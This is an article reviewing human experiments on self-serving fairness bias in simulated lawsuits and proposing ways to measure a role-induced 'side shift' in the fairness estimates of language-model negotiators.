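# Role-Assignment Timing and Role Reversal as Tests for Self-Serving Fairness in Language-Model Agents

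## Fairness estimates, bargaining failure and language-model negotiators

Self-serving fairness is the tendency of people in a dispute to judge as fair a settlement that favours their own side. Economists and psychologists have studied it for decades, often with simulated lawsuits. Researchers can now use the same method to test language models, the programs behind chat assistants. Some firms let these models negotiate for them, and a model that bargains for one side may also judge fairness in that side's favour.

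The human studies repeatedly use one lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the students playing the motorcyclist and the driver the same 27 pages of facts, testimony and witness reports, and told each that the other had exactly the same pages. Before bargaining, each student estimated a fair settlement. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes earlier sessions with this case, in which plaintiffs named higher fair settlements than defendants when they had learned their roles before reading the file, even though both sides had the same information about the accident.

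### Settlement and impasse

A settlement is an enforceable agreement in which the plaintiff gives up the claim, usually in return for a payment from the defendant. A trial also moves money from one side to the other, but both sides must pay legal costs. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, uses this to derive the conditions under which a settlement leaves both sides better off. Suppose a plaintiff sees a 70 percent chance of winning $100,000 and would spend $20,000 on the trial. He expects to net $50,000 in court, so he should accept any offer above that. Suppose the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 50 percent and would spend $25,000. She expects a trial to cost her $75,000, so she should pay anything up to that amount. Both would therefore prefer any settlement between $50,000 and $75,000 to a trial.

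In general, let *w* be the award, *p* the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning, *q* the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and *a* and *b* the trial costs of plaintiff and defendant. The plaintiff's minimum is *pw* − *a* and the defendant's maximum is *qw* + *b*. A settlement that suits both exists whenever

*pw* − *qw* ≤ *a* + *b*,

that is, unless the plaintiff's estimate of the judgment exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs. If the defendant above thought the plaintiff had only a 20 percent chance, she would pay at most $45,000 and no deal would be possible. The estimates would then lie $50,000 apart, against combined costs of $45,000. A confident plaintiff does not by himself cause a trial, since a defendant who shares his view of the case will simply pay more. The arithmetic also treats both sides as indifferent to risk. Litigants who dislike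 gambling on a judge have a further reason to settle.

Most disputes end without a trial. *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) reports that this is true of about 90 percent of cases in American state courts and over 99 percent in federal courts. These figures differ from settlement rates because they include cases that plaintiffs drop or courts dismiss or transfer, and leave out the many disputes that settle before anyone files a suit. An older estimate, in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), is that 95 percent of civil disputes settle. Failing to settle is expensive, and so are many late settlements. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) cites a study of asbestos suits in which plaintiffs received 37 cents of every dollar that the two sides spent.

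An impasse is a negotiation that ends without agreement although both sides could have gained from one. In the motorcycle case, some pairs of students reached an impasse even though a wide range of early settlements would have left both sides better off. Each student paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If a pair had not settled after half an hour, the defendant had to pay the plaintiff $30,560, the amount awarded by a judge who had read the same file. By then, each side had paid at least $25,000 in fees. If both students had foreseen the award, the plaintiff would have done better to accept anything above $5,560 at the outset than to wait for the judge, and the defendant would have done better to pay anything below $55,560.

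Landeo's review sets out two standard economic explanations for why bargaining fails. The first is that each side misjudges the likely award at random, and sometimes the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than a trial would cost them. The second is that one side has private information. For example, a defendant who knows that the plaintiff's evidence is weak will reject a demand that the plaintiff made without knowing it. Private information can't explain failures in the motorcycle case, because both students have the same pages and know it. Random error also fits poorly, because it should put the plaintiff's estimate below the defendant's about as often as above it, and in these experiments the plaintiff's estimate tended to be higher.

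Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, proposed a different cause. People dislike accepting terms they consider unfair, and will sometimes reject a deal that would leave them richer. In a complicated dispute, several settlements can seem fair, and each side tends to favour the one that suits it. Thompson and Loewenstein illustrate this with an earlier bargaining game in which two players divided 100 lottery tickets. A winning ticket paid one player $20 and the other $5. An equal split of the tickets is an obvious fair division, but so is giving 20 to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player, which equalises their expected winnings. The $20 player argued for the equal split and the $5 player for 80 tickets, and they failed to agree more often than pairs in which the $5 player did not know both prizes. When both sides of a negotiation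 are biased in this way, each thinks that it is holding out for a fair result and that its opponent is not. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from experiments and a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that such biased fairness judgments are an important cause of impasse.

### Fairness estimates, award predictions and demands

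A litigant can put at least three different figures on the same case. The amounts below are invented, but they fit the motorcycle lawsuit.

| | Plaintiff | Defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness estimate: what settlement would a neutral third party call fair? | $45,000 | $25,000 |
| Award prediction: what did the judge award on these facts? | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Opening demand or offer | $80,000 | $5,000 |

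The opening figures are $75,000 apart, but they are weak evidence of what either side believes. A plaintiff who expects to be bargained down will open high whatever he thinks is fair. Experimenters keep fairness estimates private because an estimate the opponent sees can become a demand. Landeo notes that a plaintiff might inflate his figure to draw a better offer if the defendant were going to see it. Thompson and Loewenstein had negotiators write down the fair figure "from the vantage point of a neutral third party" on a sheet the other side never saw. The term "fairness estimate" follows that wording. Negotiators are asked to judge the case with their own interests set aside, so any pull toward their own side counts as bias.

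Experimenters can score a prediction of the award against the judge's actual figure. The judge awarded $30,560, so this plaintiff guessed $9,440 too high and this defendant $10,560 too low. Experimenters can also pay for accuracy, as the researchers did with a small bonus for guesses within $5,000 of the award. They can't score a fairness estimate this way. If the plaintiff calls $45,000 fair and the defendant calls $25,000 fair, the gap is evidence that the side a person is on affects their estimate, but it doesn't show which estimate is further from the truth, or whether a true answer exists.

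A litigant's prediction of the award and view of what would be fair usually favor the same side, but they can differ. A plaintiff who thinks judges are stingy may predict $40,000 while sincerely believing that $45,000 would be fair. Researchers do not always distinguish the two estimates, although a dollar figure for one cannot be used as a figure for the other. Babcock and colleagues define self-serving bias by the gap between what plaintiffs and defendants expect from a trial, whereas Thompson and Loewenstein measured it by what each side called fair.

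Predictions and fairness estimates also block agreement in different ways. Suppose that continuing to the judge would cost each side in the table another $15,000. Their predictions differ by $20,000, less than the $30,000 they would jointly spend, so by Shavell's condition a deal is available. The plaintiff should accept anything above $25,000, and the defendant should pay anything below $35,000. But if the plaintiff rejects everything under $45,000 as unfair and the defendant rejects everything over $25,000, they will not settle. This is an extreme case. If each would accept a settlement $10,000 worse than fair, they could agree, though only at exactly $35,000. Whether a gap between fairness estimates leads to impasse therefore depends on how much money people will give up for fairness, which the estimates alone do not measure.

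### What a language-model negotiator is

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Software then samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Because of sampling, the same model given the same text may call $40,000 fair on one run and $45,000 on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence and an experimenter has to collect many.

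The context is all the text available to the model when it produces a token. The prompt is the part of the context that people or software supplied, rather than the model's own output. In the usual design, the model can process each token using only the text up to that point, so the order of a prompt matters in a way it would not for a reader who can go back and reread. Chat models divide the context into messages separated by special markers. The system message, or system prompt, normally comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions. User messages contain what the other party to the conversation sends.

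To turn such a model into a negotiator, a developer writes a program around it. For the motorcycle case, the system message might assign the role of the plaintiff's representative and state the aim and rules of bargaining, and a user message might contain the 27 pages. In each round, the program adds the defendant's latest offer to the context, samples a reply, extracts the figure from it and checks whether the two sides' figures overlap. The model keeps no memory between replies, so it has a bargaining history only if the program includes the earlier offers in the context. In this reference, "agent" means the model together with its prompt and this program.

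"User" labels a slot in the context, and the party in that slot may not be the one the model represents. Many programs deliver the opponent's offers as user messages, because those are the messages the model replies to. A model that tends to favour whoever appears as its user may then favour the opponent.

Many current models also generate reasoning text before their reply, and the reply can draw on it because it is already in the context. The opponent normally does not see this text, and some providers also hide it from the developer or supply only a summary. In a negotiation, it may contain remarks about fairness that the model leaves out of its messages to the opponent. An experimenter who wants a fairness estimate does better to ask for one directly, in a message that the opponent's model never receives.

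Language-model negotiators are in commercial use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has deployed agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. It describes the prompt as the agent's mandate, since a firm that delegates its bargaining controls the agent largely through the prompt. In the paper's own experiments, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another over supply contracts and reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time. However, they took almost three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the weakest models accepted contracts that lost one party money in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The prompts in these experiments included payoff formulas, which parties disputing an accident claim don't have, so the near-absence of impasse may not carry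 over to lawsuits. It does suggest that counting failed negotiations is a poor way to detect a biased sense of fairness, since a model could have one and still agree to a contract.

### Two questions about a model's fairness estimates

The measure used here is the side shift, which is the fairness estimate a model gives as plaintiff minus the one it gives as defendant in the same case. The figures in the table would give a side shift of $20,000. "Self-serving" describes only the direction of the shift, not what a model wants. Students in the lawsuit experiments could earn money or grade points, whereas a model's stake in the outcome is only described in its prompt. Models also may not favour their own side as people do. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models assigned the part of one player in a division problem sometimes favoured that player and sometimes gave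 up part of that player's share.

An experiment must also separate the effect of the side from the effect of the prompt's wording. If the plaintiff's version of a prompt describes the injuries before the driver's account, and the defendant's version reverses the order, a $20,000 difference between the answers might come entirely from the order. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) warns that the description of a game may accidentally favour one side, for instance by mentioning a place or an employment relationship, and that whoever opens the bargaining may gain from making the first offer. It therefore has every agent play both sides and both starting positions, then averages the outcomes. This works for ranking models against each other, but averaging removes the difference between the sides, which is what a side shift measures.

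Role-play is a harder problem. Babcock and colleagues worried that students who believed litigants were biased might act biased because they thought the role called for it, and used grades and payments to keep them focused on the outcome. An experimenter can promise a model a bonus, but the promise is only more text in the prompt. Suppose a model is told in the system message to demand the highest possible payment for the plaintiff, and is then asked what a neutral third party would call fair. If it answers $45,000, that may be its estimate of a fair payment, or it may still be playing the advocate, even though the question was meant to set that role aside. The role is also assigned by text in the prompt, so no experiment can change a model's side without changing the prompt.

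## The human experiments on when a litigant learns its side

In the earliest experiment with the motorcycle case, *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), every student knew their side before reading the file. Each student predicted the award and estimated a fair amount before bargaining began. In a review of legal experiments, McAdams (1998) reports that plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', and their fairness estimates $17,709 higher, which is more than half of what the judge awarded. The gap in fairness estimates is the closest human figure to a side shift, although it compares different people, whereas a side shift compares one model with itself.

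Participants were randomly assigned to play the motorcyclist or the driver, so a gap this large must come from the side they were given, not from the kind of person who ends up suing. Pairs whose estimates were further apart also settled less often, and the gap in fairness estimates predicted settlement slightly better than the gap in award predictions did.

The experimenters also varied the legal costs, which had no significant effect on how often pairs settled. Under Shavell's condition, higher costs should have led to more settlements, because they widen the range of payments that both sides prefer to a trial. McAdams relays the paper's explanation that students judged fairness only on the merits of the accident, which have nothing to do with legal fees. That may be right, but it can't be the full explanation. McAdams also describes an experiment by Stanley and Coursey in which a coloured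 chip drawn from an urn decided the "trial". Higher costs did not raise the settlement rate there either, even though there was no accident to judge.

The link between gap and impasse was still only a correlation, because the experimenters had randomised the side each student took but not how far apart a pair's estimates were. A combative student might write down an extreme figure and also turn down reasonable offers, giving the pair a wide gap and an impasse even if the figure had no influence on the bargaining. A student who read the file carelessly might likewise misjudge the award and then bargain badly. A failed negotiation can't have widened the gap, because students gave their estimates before they bargained. To show that biased estimates cause impasse, experimenters had to change the bias and see whether the settlement rate changed with it.

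### Changing when students learned their side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) varied when participants learned which side of a legal case they were on. The participants were graduate students in business, law and public policy. Autor (2006) describes the procedure in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. The case file came from an actual Texas case, and the students knew that a judge there had already ruled on it.

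The experimenters paid the students according to the outcome of the bargaining. They gave the defendant $10, and every $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth $1, so a $40,000 settlement moved $4 to the plaintiff and left the defendant with $6. Every five minutes, both students simultaneously submitted sealed bids. If the defendant's bid was at least as high as the plaintiff's, the case settled at the midpoint. If it was lower, each student lost 50 cents in legal fees and they kept bargaining. A pair that had not settled by the sixth bid got the judge's award of $30,560, and by then each student had lost $2.50 in fees. An impasse therefore used up half of the $10 in fees, leaving the plaintiff with 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44. If they had settled at the judge's figure on the first bid, they would have had $3.06 and $6.94.

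Participants earned a $1 bonus for accurately predicting the award, and $10,000 of settlement money was also worth $1. A plaintiff who convinced himself of an optimistic prediction therefore risked losing the bonus.

One group of students followed the role-first order. They learned their side, read the file, predicted the award, gave a fairness estimate and then bargained. The other group followed the estimate-first order. They read the file, predicted the award and gave a fairness estimate without knowing which side they would be on, and learned it just before the bargaining began.

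McAdams reports that 72 percent of the role-first pairs settled, compared with 94 percent of the estimate-first pairs. Both groups had the same file, judge and fees, so the change of order probably caused the difference.

According to McAdams, plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates differed only when they had learned their sides before reading the case. Students who gave their estimates before learning their sides could have differed only by chance, since a future plaintiff who doesn't know her role has no reason to name a higher figure than anyone else. Babcock and colleagues later wrote that students who learned their role late "did not reveal a self-serving bias", but those students had given their estimates before learning it. The lack of a difference therefore doesn't show that people who read a case neutrally stay neutral once they have a side. Testing that would require a second estimate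 after they learned their side.

The bargaining results are better evidence on this point. If the students who made their estimates before learning their side had become as biased as the others once they learned it, they should have failed to settle about as often. They failed about a fifth as often, so either they developed little bias in the time they had, or the bias did not make them hold out.

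According to Autor, the design rests on the hypothesis that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once one has made it. But students in the estimate-first group had both read the file without a side and written down a figure, so the 1995 experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Someone who has just written that $30,000 is fair may feel bound by that figure on becoming the plaintiff, whatever they now think of the testimony. Separating the effects would take a group that reads the file, learns its side and only then gives an estimate. McAdams concludes that people interpret information egoistically when they have a stake at the time they receive it. The results fit that conclusion, but they are also consistent with the written figure causing much of the difference between the groups.

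### Whether the gap explains the failures

Students in the role-first group knew their side for longer, which may have affected more than their estimates. They could have planned a strategy while reading or grown attached to winning. Either might have made them tougher bargainers without changing what they thought was fair.

The experimenters checked for this with a statistical control, testing whether the order of events still predicts settlement among pairs whose estimates are equally far apart. If extra time to prepare made people tougher, a role-first pair with a $5,000 gap should be less likely to settle than an estimate-first pair with the same gap. Autor notes that once the analysis controls for differences in perceptions, role assignment no longer seems to matter. If so, the order of events affects impasse through the gap in estimates, and planning or attachment adds little.

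This is weaker evidence than the difference in settlement rates. The experimenters randomised neither the size of the gap nor the temperament of each pair, so combative students could still confound this part of the analysis. The control could also have missed a small effect of preparation. The estimate-first group offers a cleaner comparison. Its members wrote their figures before they had sides, so if chance then assigned the sides, it also decided whether the student with the higher figure became the plaintiff. If pairs settled less often when that student became the plaintiff, temperament could not explain the difference, because both sets of pairs would include equally combative people.

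The experiment also looked at how being assigned a side might change a student's estimate. After bargaining, the students rated 16 arguments, eight for each side, from 0 to 10 on how important a judge would find them. Two people who agree on every fact can still reach different figures if they weigh the arguments differently. In an invented example, one person gives a 9 to an argument about the driver's carelessness and a 3 to one about the motorcyclist's speed, and the other does the reverse. Ratings that lean toward the rater's own side would suggest selective weighing. Babcock and Loewenstein, reviewing their experiments two years later, concluded that the bias results from selective evaluation of information.

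These ratings are limited evidence because the students gave them after spending up to half an hour arguing for their side, and people can persuade themselves by arguing. But both groups had argued, so self-persuasion alone should not make the role-first students' ratings more one-sided than those of the estimate-first students.

### How far apart the failing pairs were

Babcock and colleagues used the same lawsuit in their 1997 study, with 98 MBA students. Everyone learned their side before reading the case file and gave their estimates before bargaining. In the control group of 26 pairs, plaintiffs' award predictions were on average $21,783 higher than defendants', and 35 percent of pairs reached an impasse. The average pair spent a combined $27,308 on legal fees, nearly as much as the judge had awarded. In the other 23 pairs, each student also listed the weaknesses in their own case after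 reading the file. The average gap in that group was $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle.

Across all 49 pairs, the 39 that settled had an average gap of $6,562, and the 10 that did not had an average gap of $41,800. These figures do not describe only ordinary, untreated bargainers, because they include the 23 pairs who had listed their weaknesses, 22 of which settled. Gaps in those pairs were often large, but the defendant predicted the higher award about as often as the plaintiff did, so the gaps largely cancelled out and lowered the $6,562 average. The published averages allow a rough correction. If the one weakness-listing pair that failed to settle had a gap typical of failing pairs, the 17 control pairs that settled had an average gap of about $11,000, which is still only about a quarter of $41,800.

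The average failing pair's award predictions differed by $41,800, which was not quite enough to rule out a deal at the start. Going all the way to the judge would cost the pair $50,000 in fees, so by Shavell's condition there was a range of about $8,000 within which both students should have preferred to settle at the first bid. After one failed bid, only $40,000 in fees remained to be saved, and the predictions no longer left any range for a settlement. One or both students may have held out for a better price or refused terms that seemed unfair. Award predictions can't distinguish these, and they are not fairness estimates, so the $41,800 doesn't show how large a side shift would have to be before a negotiation failed.

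In one study, the experimenters narrowed the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predicted awards by withholding students' roles. In the other, they narrowed it by asking students to list weaknesses in their own case. More pairs settled both times, and it would be surprising for two such different changes to have this effect if the gap had nothing to do with it. In the second study's control group, pairs with wider gaps took longer to settle, but there was no such relationship among students who had listed weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues suggest that the list also reduced the influence of whatever gap was left. If so, the fall in impasse from 35 to 4 percent came partly from students being more willing to compromise, and only partly from the narrower gap.

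### Replication and tests with advocates

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and reported results largely in line with the original. This replication is the most direct support for the timing effect because a separate team used the same design.

Two other studies gave people the role of an advocate instead of a litigant, which is closer to the position of a language-model negotiator, since it usually bargains for someone else. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used law students in a mock appeal, and *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) used students of various subjects in a mock criminal case. Neither study collected fairness estimates or had a group that read the case before learning its side.

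| Experiment | When participants learned their side | When they gave their estimate | What they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 lawsuit | Before reading | Before bargaining | Award and fair settlement |
| 1995 lawsuit, role-first group | Before reading | Before bargaining | Award and fair settlement |
| 1995 lawsuit, estimate-first group | After giving their estimates | Before learning their side | Award and fair settlement |
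| Babcock and colleagues, 1997 | Before reading | Before bargaining | Award and fair settlement |
| Spamann | Before reading the case | After arguing it | Which side would win |
| Engel and Glöckner | Before reading the evidence | After finishing the advocate's task | Whether a court convicted |

In Spamann's experiment, 391 students at two American law schools argued an insider-trading appeal in groups of three. One spoke for the government, one spoke for the accused trader, and one played a Supreme Court justice, with roles assigned at random. After the argument, 50 percent of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with 20 percent of the trader's advocates and 40 percent of the justices. The 30-point difference between the advocates has a margin of error of about 11 points. Because this difference is an average, it reveals little about how many students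 were biased. Spamann points out that it could arise even if 70 percent of them had no bias.

In one semester of Spamann's study, students learned their role five days before the argument. In the other five semesters, they learned it in class and had between 15 and 30 minutes to read before a ten-minute argument. Spamann's introduction describes the difference between the two sides as starker with the shorter notice. But the difference was 31 points for students who learned their role in class and saw no reminder to be neutral, and 29 points for those with five days' notice, which is far too small a gap to distinguish from chance. Spamann also did not randomise the notice period. The five-day group had only 51 advocates, who were given a much longer text to read and 24 minutes to argue. The study shows that 40 minutes in a role is enough to produce a large bias, but it gives no good reason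 to think that more time makes the bias larger or smaller.

In the last two semesters, half the students saw a reminder, before making their prediction, that advocates were now stepping out of their role and should answer as "a neutral, sober observer". Among students who saw it, the gap between the two sides was 26 points, with a margin of error just as large, so the reminder may have had some effect, but Spamann could not detect one. This matters for fairness estimates because the usual question gives a similar reminder by asking for the view of a neutral third party, and asking people to be neutral is evidently not enough to make them neutral.

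The reminder did appear to make students more likely to predict a government win. In those two semesters, 42 percent of the students who saw it predicted one, compared with 24 percent of those who did not. An experimenter who had questioned only the government's advocates might have concluded that the reminder made them more biased. Subtracting one side's answers from the other's removes any change that affects both sides equally.

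### Bias after the role has ended

In the 1993 and 1995 experiments, students gave their estimates while they could still win money from the other side. Engel and Glöckner removed that motive. Their participants played interns for the prosecution or the defence, read evidence about an employee accused of stealing from the company safe, and spent 20 minutes outlining a pleading for their side. They then only had to predict how a real court had decided the same case, and the only performance pay was a bonus for a correct prediction. The court was a panel of four German judges, three of whom would have convicted.

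With a bonus of €5, 64 percent of the prosecution's interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of the defence's. In a second experiment, the bonus was €100, which the experimenters paid in one case out of ten. Participants took much longer to decide, but the difference was about the same, 56 percent against 40. Neither result is strong alone, because the first difference is significant only on a one-sided test and the second narrowly misses even that standard. They are more convincing because they agree with each other and with Spamann's larger study.

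A person can therefore be biased toward a side without anything to gain, which is why Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias". The distinction matters for language models because a prompt can give a model a role without describing a payoff. It is less clear how long the effect lasts in people. Engel and Glöckner asked for the prediction immediately after the pleading, and they cite earlier work in which similar distortions disappeared after a while.

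Their experiments also show selective weighing in more detail than the 16 ratings in the lawsuit. Before anyone had a role, participants rated the same kinds of evidence in everyday stories. In one, they judged how strongly a bystander's 95 percent certainty showed that a particular person had brought flowers for a colleague. They rated the evidence again at the end, on a scale from −500 to 500. In the first experiment, the main change was that participants discounted evidence that hurt their side. The prosecution's interns lowered their rating of the evidence for innocence by 125 points and raised that of the evidence for guilt by only 10. The defence's interns lowered their rating of the evidence for guilt by about 55 points and that of the evidence for innocence by about 16.

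Once the analysis accounted for these changes, the role no longer had an effect on the predicted verdict. How often participants looked up each piece of evidence did not explain the effect, so the bias doesn't seem to come from reading only the favourable parts of the file. However, participants gave their final ratings after predicting the verdict, and some may have adjusted the ratings to fit their prediction. The ratings would then be partly a result of the biased prediction, not its cause.

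Participants who took longer than average to make the prediction showed no clear bias in either experiment, while the quicker ones did. Because participants chose how long to think, this does not establish that careful thought removes the bias. Those who were less biased to begin with may have taken longer because they found the case harder to decide.

A third experiment, with only 29 people, examined how the role affected plea bargaining. Prosecutors named the lowest penalty they would accept and defenders the highest, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the two ranges overlapped, the midpoint became the penalty, and otherwise the case went to court. Prosecutors asked for significantly more than defenders offered, and half of the defenders offered nothing. But participants could benefit from exaggerating, because under a midpoint rule a prosecutor who asks for a little more gets a higher penalty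 whenever the deal still goes through. This makes the gap weaker evidence of bias than Engel and Glöckner claim, since they argue that exaggerating would only have reduced the chance of a deal. The sealed bids in the motorcycle lawsuit created the same incentive. An offer under these rules reflects both what a person believes and what they hope to get, and the participants' offers were only moderately related to how likely they thought it was that the defendant was guilty.

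## Defining and measuring a shift in fairness estimates

Measuring a side shift takes many answers from each side, because a model's estimates vary from run to run. Let F(plaintiff) be its average fairness estimate as the plaintiff, and F(defendant) its average as the defendant on the same case. The side shift is

*S* = F(plaintiff) − F(defendant).

Suppose a model's estimates average $41,000 when it represents the motorcyclist and $27,000 when it represents the driver. Then *S* is $14,000, and the positive value means that the model favours whichever side it represents.

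A $14,000 shift would be large in a dispute over $50,000 and trivial in one over $5 million. Dividing the shift by the amount the plaintiff sues for gives its scaled form, *S* / claim, which for this shift is 0.14 in a $100,000 lawsuit. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) similarly compares nine bargaining experiments by expressing each result as a fraction of the money at stake. *The New Settlement Tools* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) reports that in the 1993 experiment with the motorcycle case, plaintiffs on average called $37,028 fair and defendants $19,318, a scaled gap of about 0.18.

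A weakness of the scaled form is that it depends on the size of the claim, which the plaintiff chooses. If the motorcyclist had sued for $200,000 over the same injuries and nobody's estimate had changed, the scaled gap would have halved. Reporting the dollar figure as well is therefore safer.

### The neutral baseline

*S* does not show whether the shift comes from the plaintiff's role, the defendant's or both. To find out, an experimenter can give the same model the same file with no side assigned. The average of those estimates, F(neutral), is the neutral baseline, and it divides the shift into two parts:

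*S* = [F(plaintiff) − F(neutral)] + [F(neutral) − F(defendant)].

If the model in the example averages $33,000 when assigned no side, the plaintiff's role raises its estimate by $8,000 and the defendant's role lowers it by $6,000. The two shifts can be much less equal. In Spamann's mock appeal, if we treat the justices as neutral, the trader's advocates moved twice as far from them as the government's advocates did.

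Konow takes the standard for an unbiased judgment from Adam Smith's impartial spectator, someone who knows the facts but has no stake in them. A model with no assigned side resembles this spectator if it gets the whole file rather than a summary. It may still not be impartial, because training could have left it with a general sympathy for injured people who sue. That sympathy would affect the two parts differently from how it affects *S*. The invented figures below add $4,000 of such sympathy to the example in three different ways.

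| Where the sympathy appears | Plaintiff | Neutral | Defendant | *S* | Plaintiff's part | Defendant's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $41,000 | $33,000 | $27,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| In all three answers | $45,000 | $37,000 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Only when the model has a side | $45,000 | $33,000 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Only when the model has no side | $41,000 | $37,000 | $27,000 | $14,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |

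*S* is $14,000 in every row because the sympathy raises both sides' estimates equally or raises neither. The parts change whenever the neutral prompt brings out more or less sympathy than the prompts that assign a role, which could easily happen because a neutral prompt has to describe the model's task in different words. The parts look unaffected in the second row, but even there they don't show how far each estimate is from an impartial figure. If $33,000 is impartial, the plaintiff's estimate is $12,000 too high and the defendant's only $2,000 too low.

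The sympathy cancels only if it adds the same number of dollars to both estimates. A model that inflates every estimate by 20 percent would have a side shift of $16,800 instead of $14,000. *S* can also shrink near the limits of the scale. If a model with no side already estimates that the driver owes nothing, representing the driver can't lower its estimate.

### Gallice's test

Gallice (2011), in *Self-serving biased reference points*, proposes a test that needs no baseline. A reference point is the outcome against which a person judges gains and losses, such as what they already have, expect or think they deserve. Gallice assumes that a biased person sets a higher reference point than an unbiased counterpart would, and that unbiased reference points add up to exactly the amount being shared. If the reference points add up to more than that, at least one person must be biased.

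In the invented example, the model as plaintiff thinks that $41,000 of the disputed $100,000 should go to its side. As defendant, it thinks its side should pay $27,000 and keep $73,000. The two shares add up to $114,000, which is $14,000 too much. This excess is the same as the side shift, whatever the size of the claim *C*:

F(plaintiff) + [*C* − F(defendant)] − *C* = F(plaintiff) − F(defendant).

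With two sides and one case, then, Gallice's test amounts to checking whether *S* is above zero.

The test can't identify who is biased, but Gallice gives a procedure for finding the smallest possible number of biased people. It starts with the lowest reference point and adds the next lowest until the total exceeds the amount being divided. If four people claim 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of a sum, the first claim fits but the first two add up to 1.1, so at least three of the four are biased. In a lawsuit with two sides, the procedure can never show that more than one side is biased, because neither side's fair share is larger than the whole claim. A neutral baseline gives more information. Gallice has to treat the unbiased counterpart as hypothetical, but an experimenter can run a model without assigning it a side and see what it answers.

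Gallice also excludes reference points that add up to less than the total, arguing that the evidence for a "self-defeating bias" in people is much weaker. That is a poor assumption for language models, some of which have given up part of their own side's share in division problems.

A more serious problem is the assumption that unbiased people agree. Two careful readers of an ambiguous file will rarely give the same figure. If their roles are assigned at random, the reader with the higher figure will be the plaintiff about half the time, and Gallice's test would classify each of those pairs as biased.

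*Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003) reports an experiment in Vienna in which 90 students took a general knowledge quiz in pairs. The higher scorer in each pair (the winner) earned a claim to a salary of 1,660 points, and the other (the loser) earned a claim to 830. In almost every pair, a roll of the dice then cut the budget to 2,050 points, and the students had to agree on how to split it or get nothing. Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down a fair division. On average, winners thought the winner should get 64.0 percent, and losers thought the winner should get 61.6 percent. This gap is small and only weakly significant. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares the two students thought fair for themselves added up to more than the budget, but chance alone could have produced about as many such pairs.

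Disagreements of this kind can still affect bargaining. The pairs with incompatible views took 737 seconds on average to agree, compared with 435 seconds for the other pairs. But evidence of bias has to come from plaintiffs giving higher figures than defendants on average, not from a disagreement within one pair.

### Wording the question

The question "What would be a fair settlement?" doesn't specify whose idea of fairness to use. An agent representing the plaintiff could reasonably take it to mean a settlement that should satisfy its client. Gächter and Riedl adapted their question from the 1995 lawsuit experiment and asked what would be fair "from the vantage point of a non-involved neutral arbitrator". They required two exact amounts, not ranges, that added up to the full budget. They also promised that no other participant would see the answer. All of this is easy to copy in a prompt,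 and exact amounts are especially useful because a program can't average replies such as "somewhere between $20,000 and $50,000".

Even this wording is somewhat ambiguous, because a student can answer by deciding what is fair or by guessing what arbitrators usually order. If a model answers the second way and predicts that arbitrators tend to split the difference, it may name half the claim in either role. *S* would then be zero, whatever settlement the model would otherwise have estimated to be fair.

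Only one of the three questions, the award prediction, has a factual answer to score against. According to Chao and colleagues, plaintiffs in the 1993 experiment predicted an average award of $38,953 and defendants $24,426, which were $8,393 above and $6,134 below the judge's figure of $30,560. The judge's award serves as a neutral baseline, although it is only one judge's decision. Published papers about the experiment include this figure, so a language model trained on one of them might simply recall it. Testing models on an unpublished case would avoid this problem.

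A shift in fairness estimates can't be inferred from a shift in award predictions, because the same treatment can affect the two differently. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) randomly assigned 468 American law students to act as counsel for the plaintiff or the defendant in a personal injury case. Half of them had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The exercise reduced the bias in their predictions of what a court would do, but the bias in what they considered fair persisted.

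### Difficult cases for the definition

Suppose a model calls $27,000 fair as the plaintiff and $33,000 fair as the defendant. Its side shift is −$6,000, so its role moves its estimate in the other side's favour. This effect could cost a client money, but it is not self-serving. Negative shifts can also cancel positive ones in an average. A model with a shift of $10,000 in half of its cases and −$10,000 in the other half has an average of zero, the same as a model that never shifts. Publishing the shift for each case lets readers tell the two models apart.

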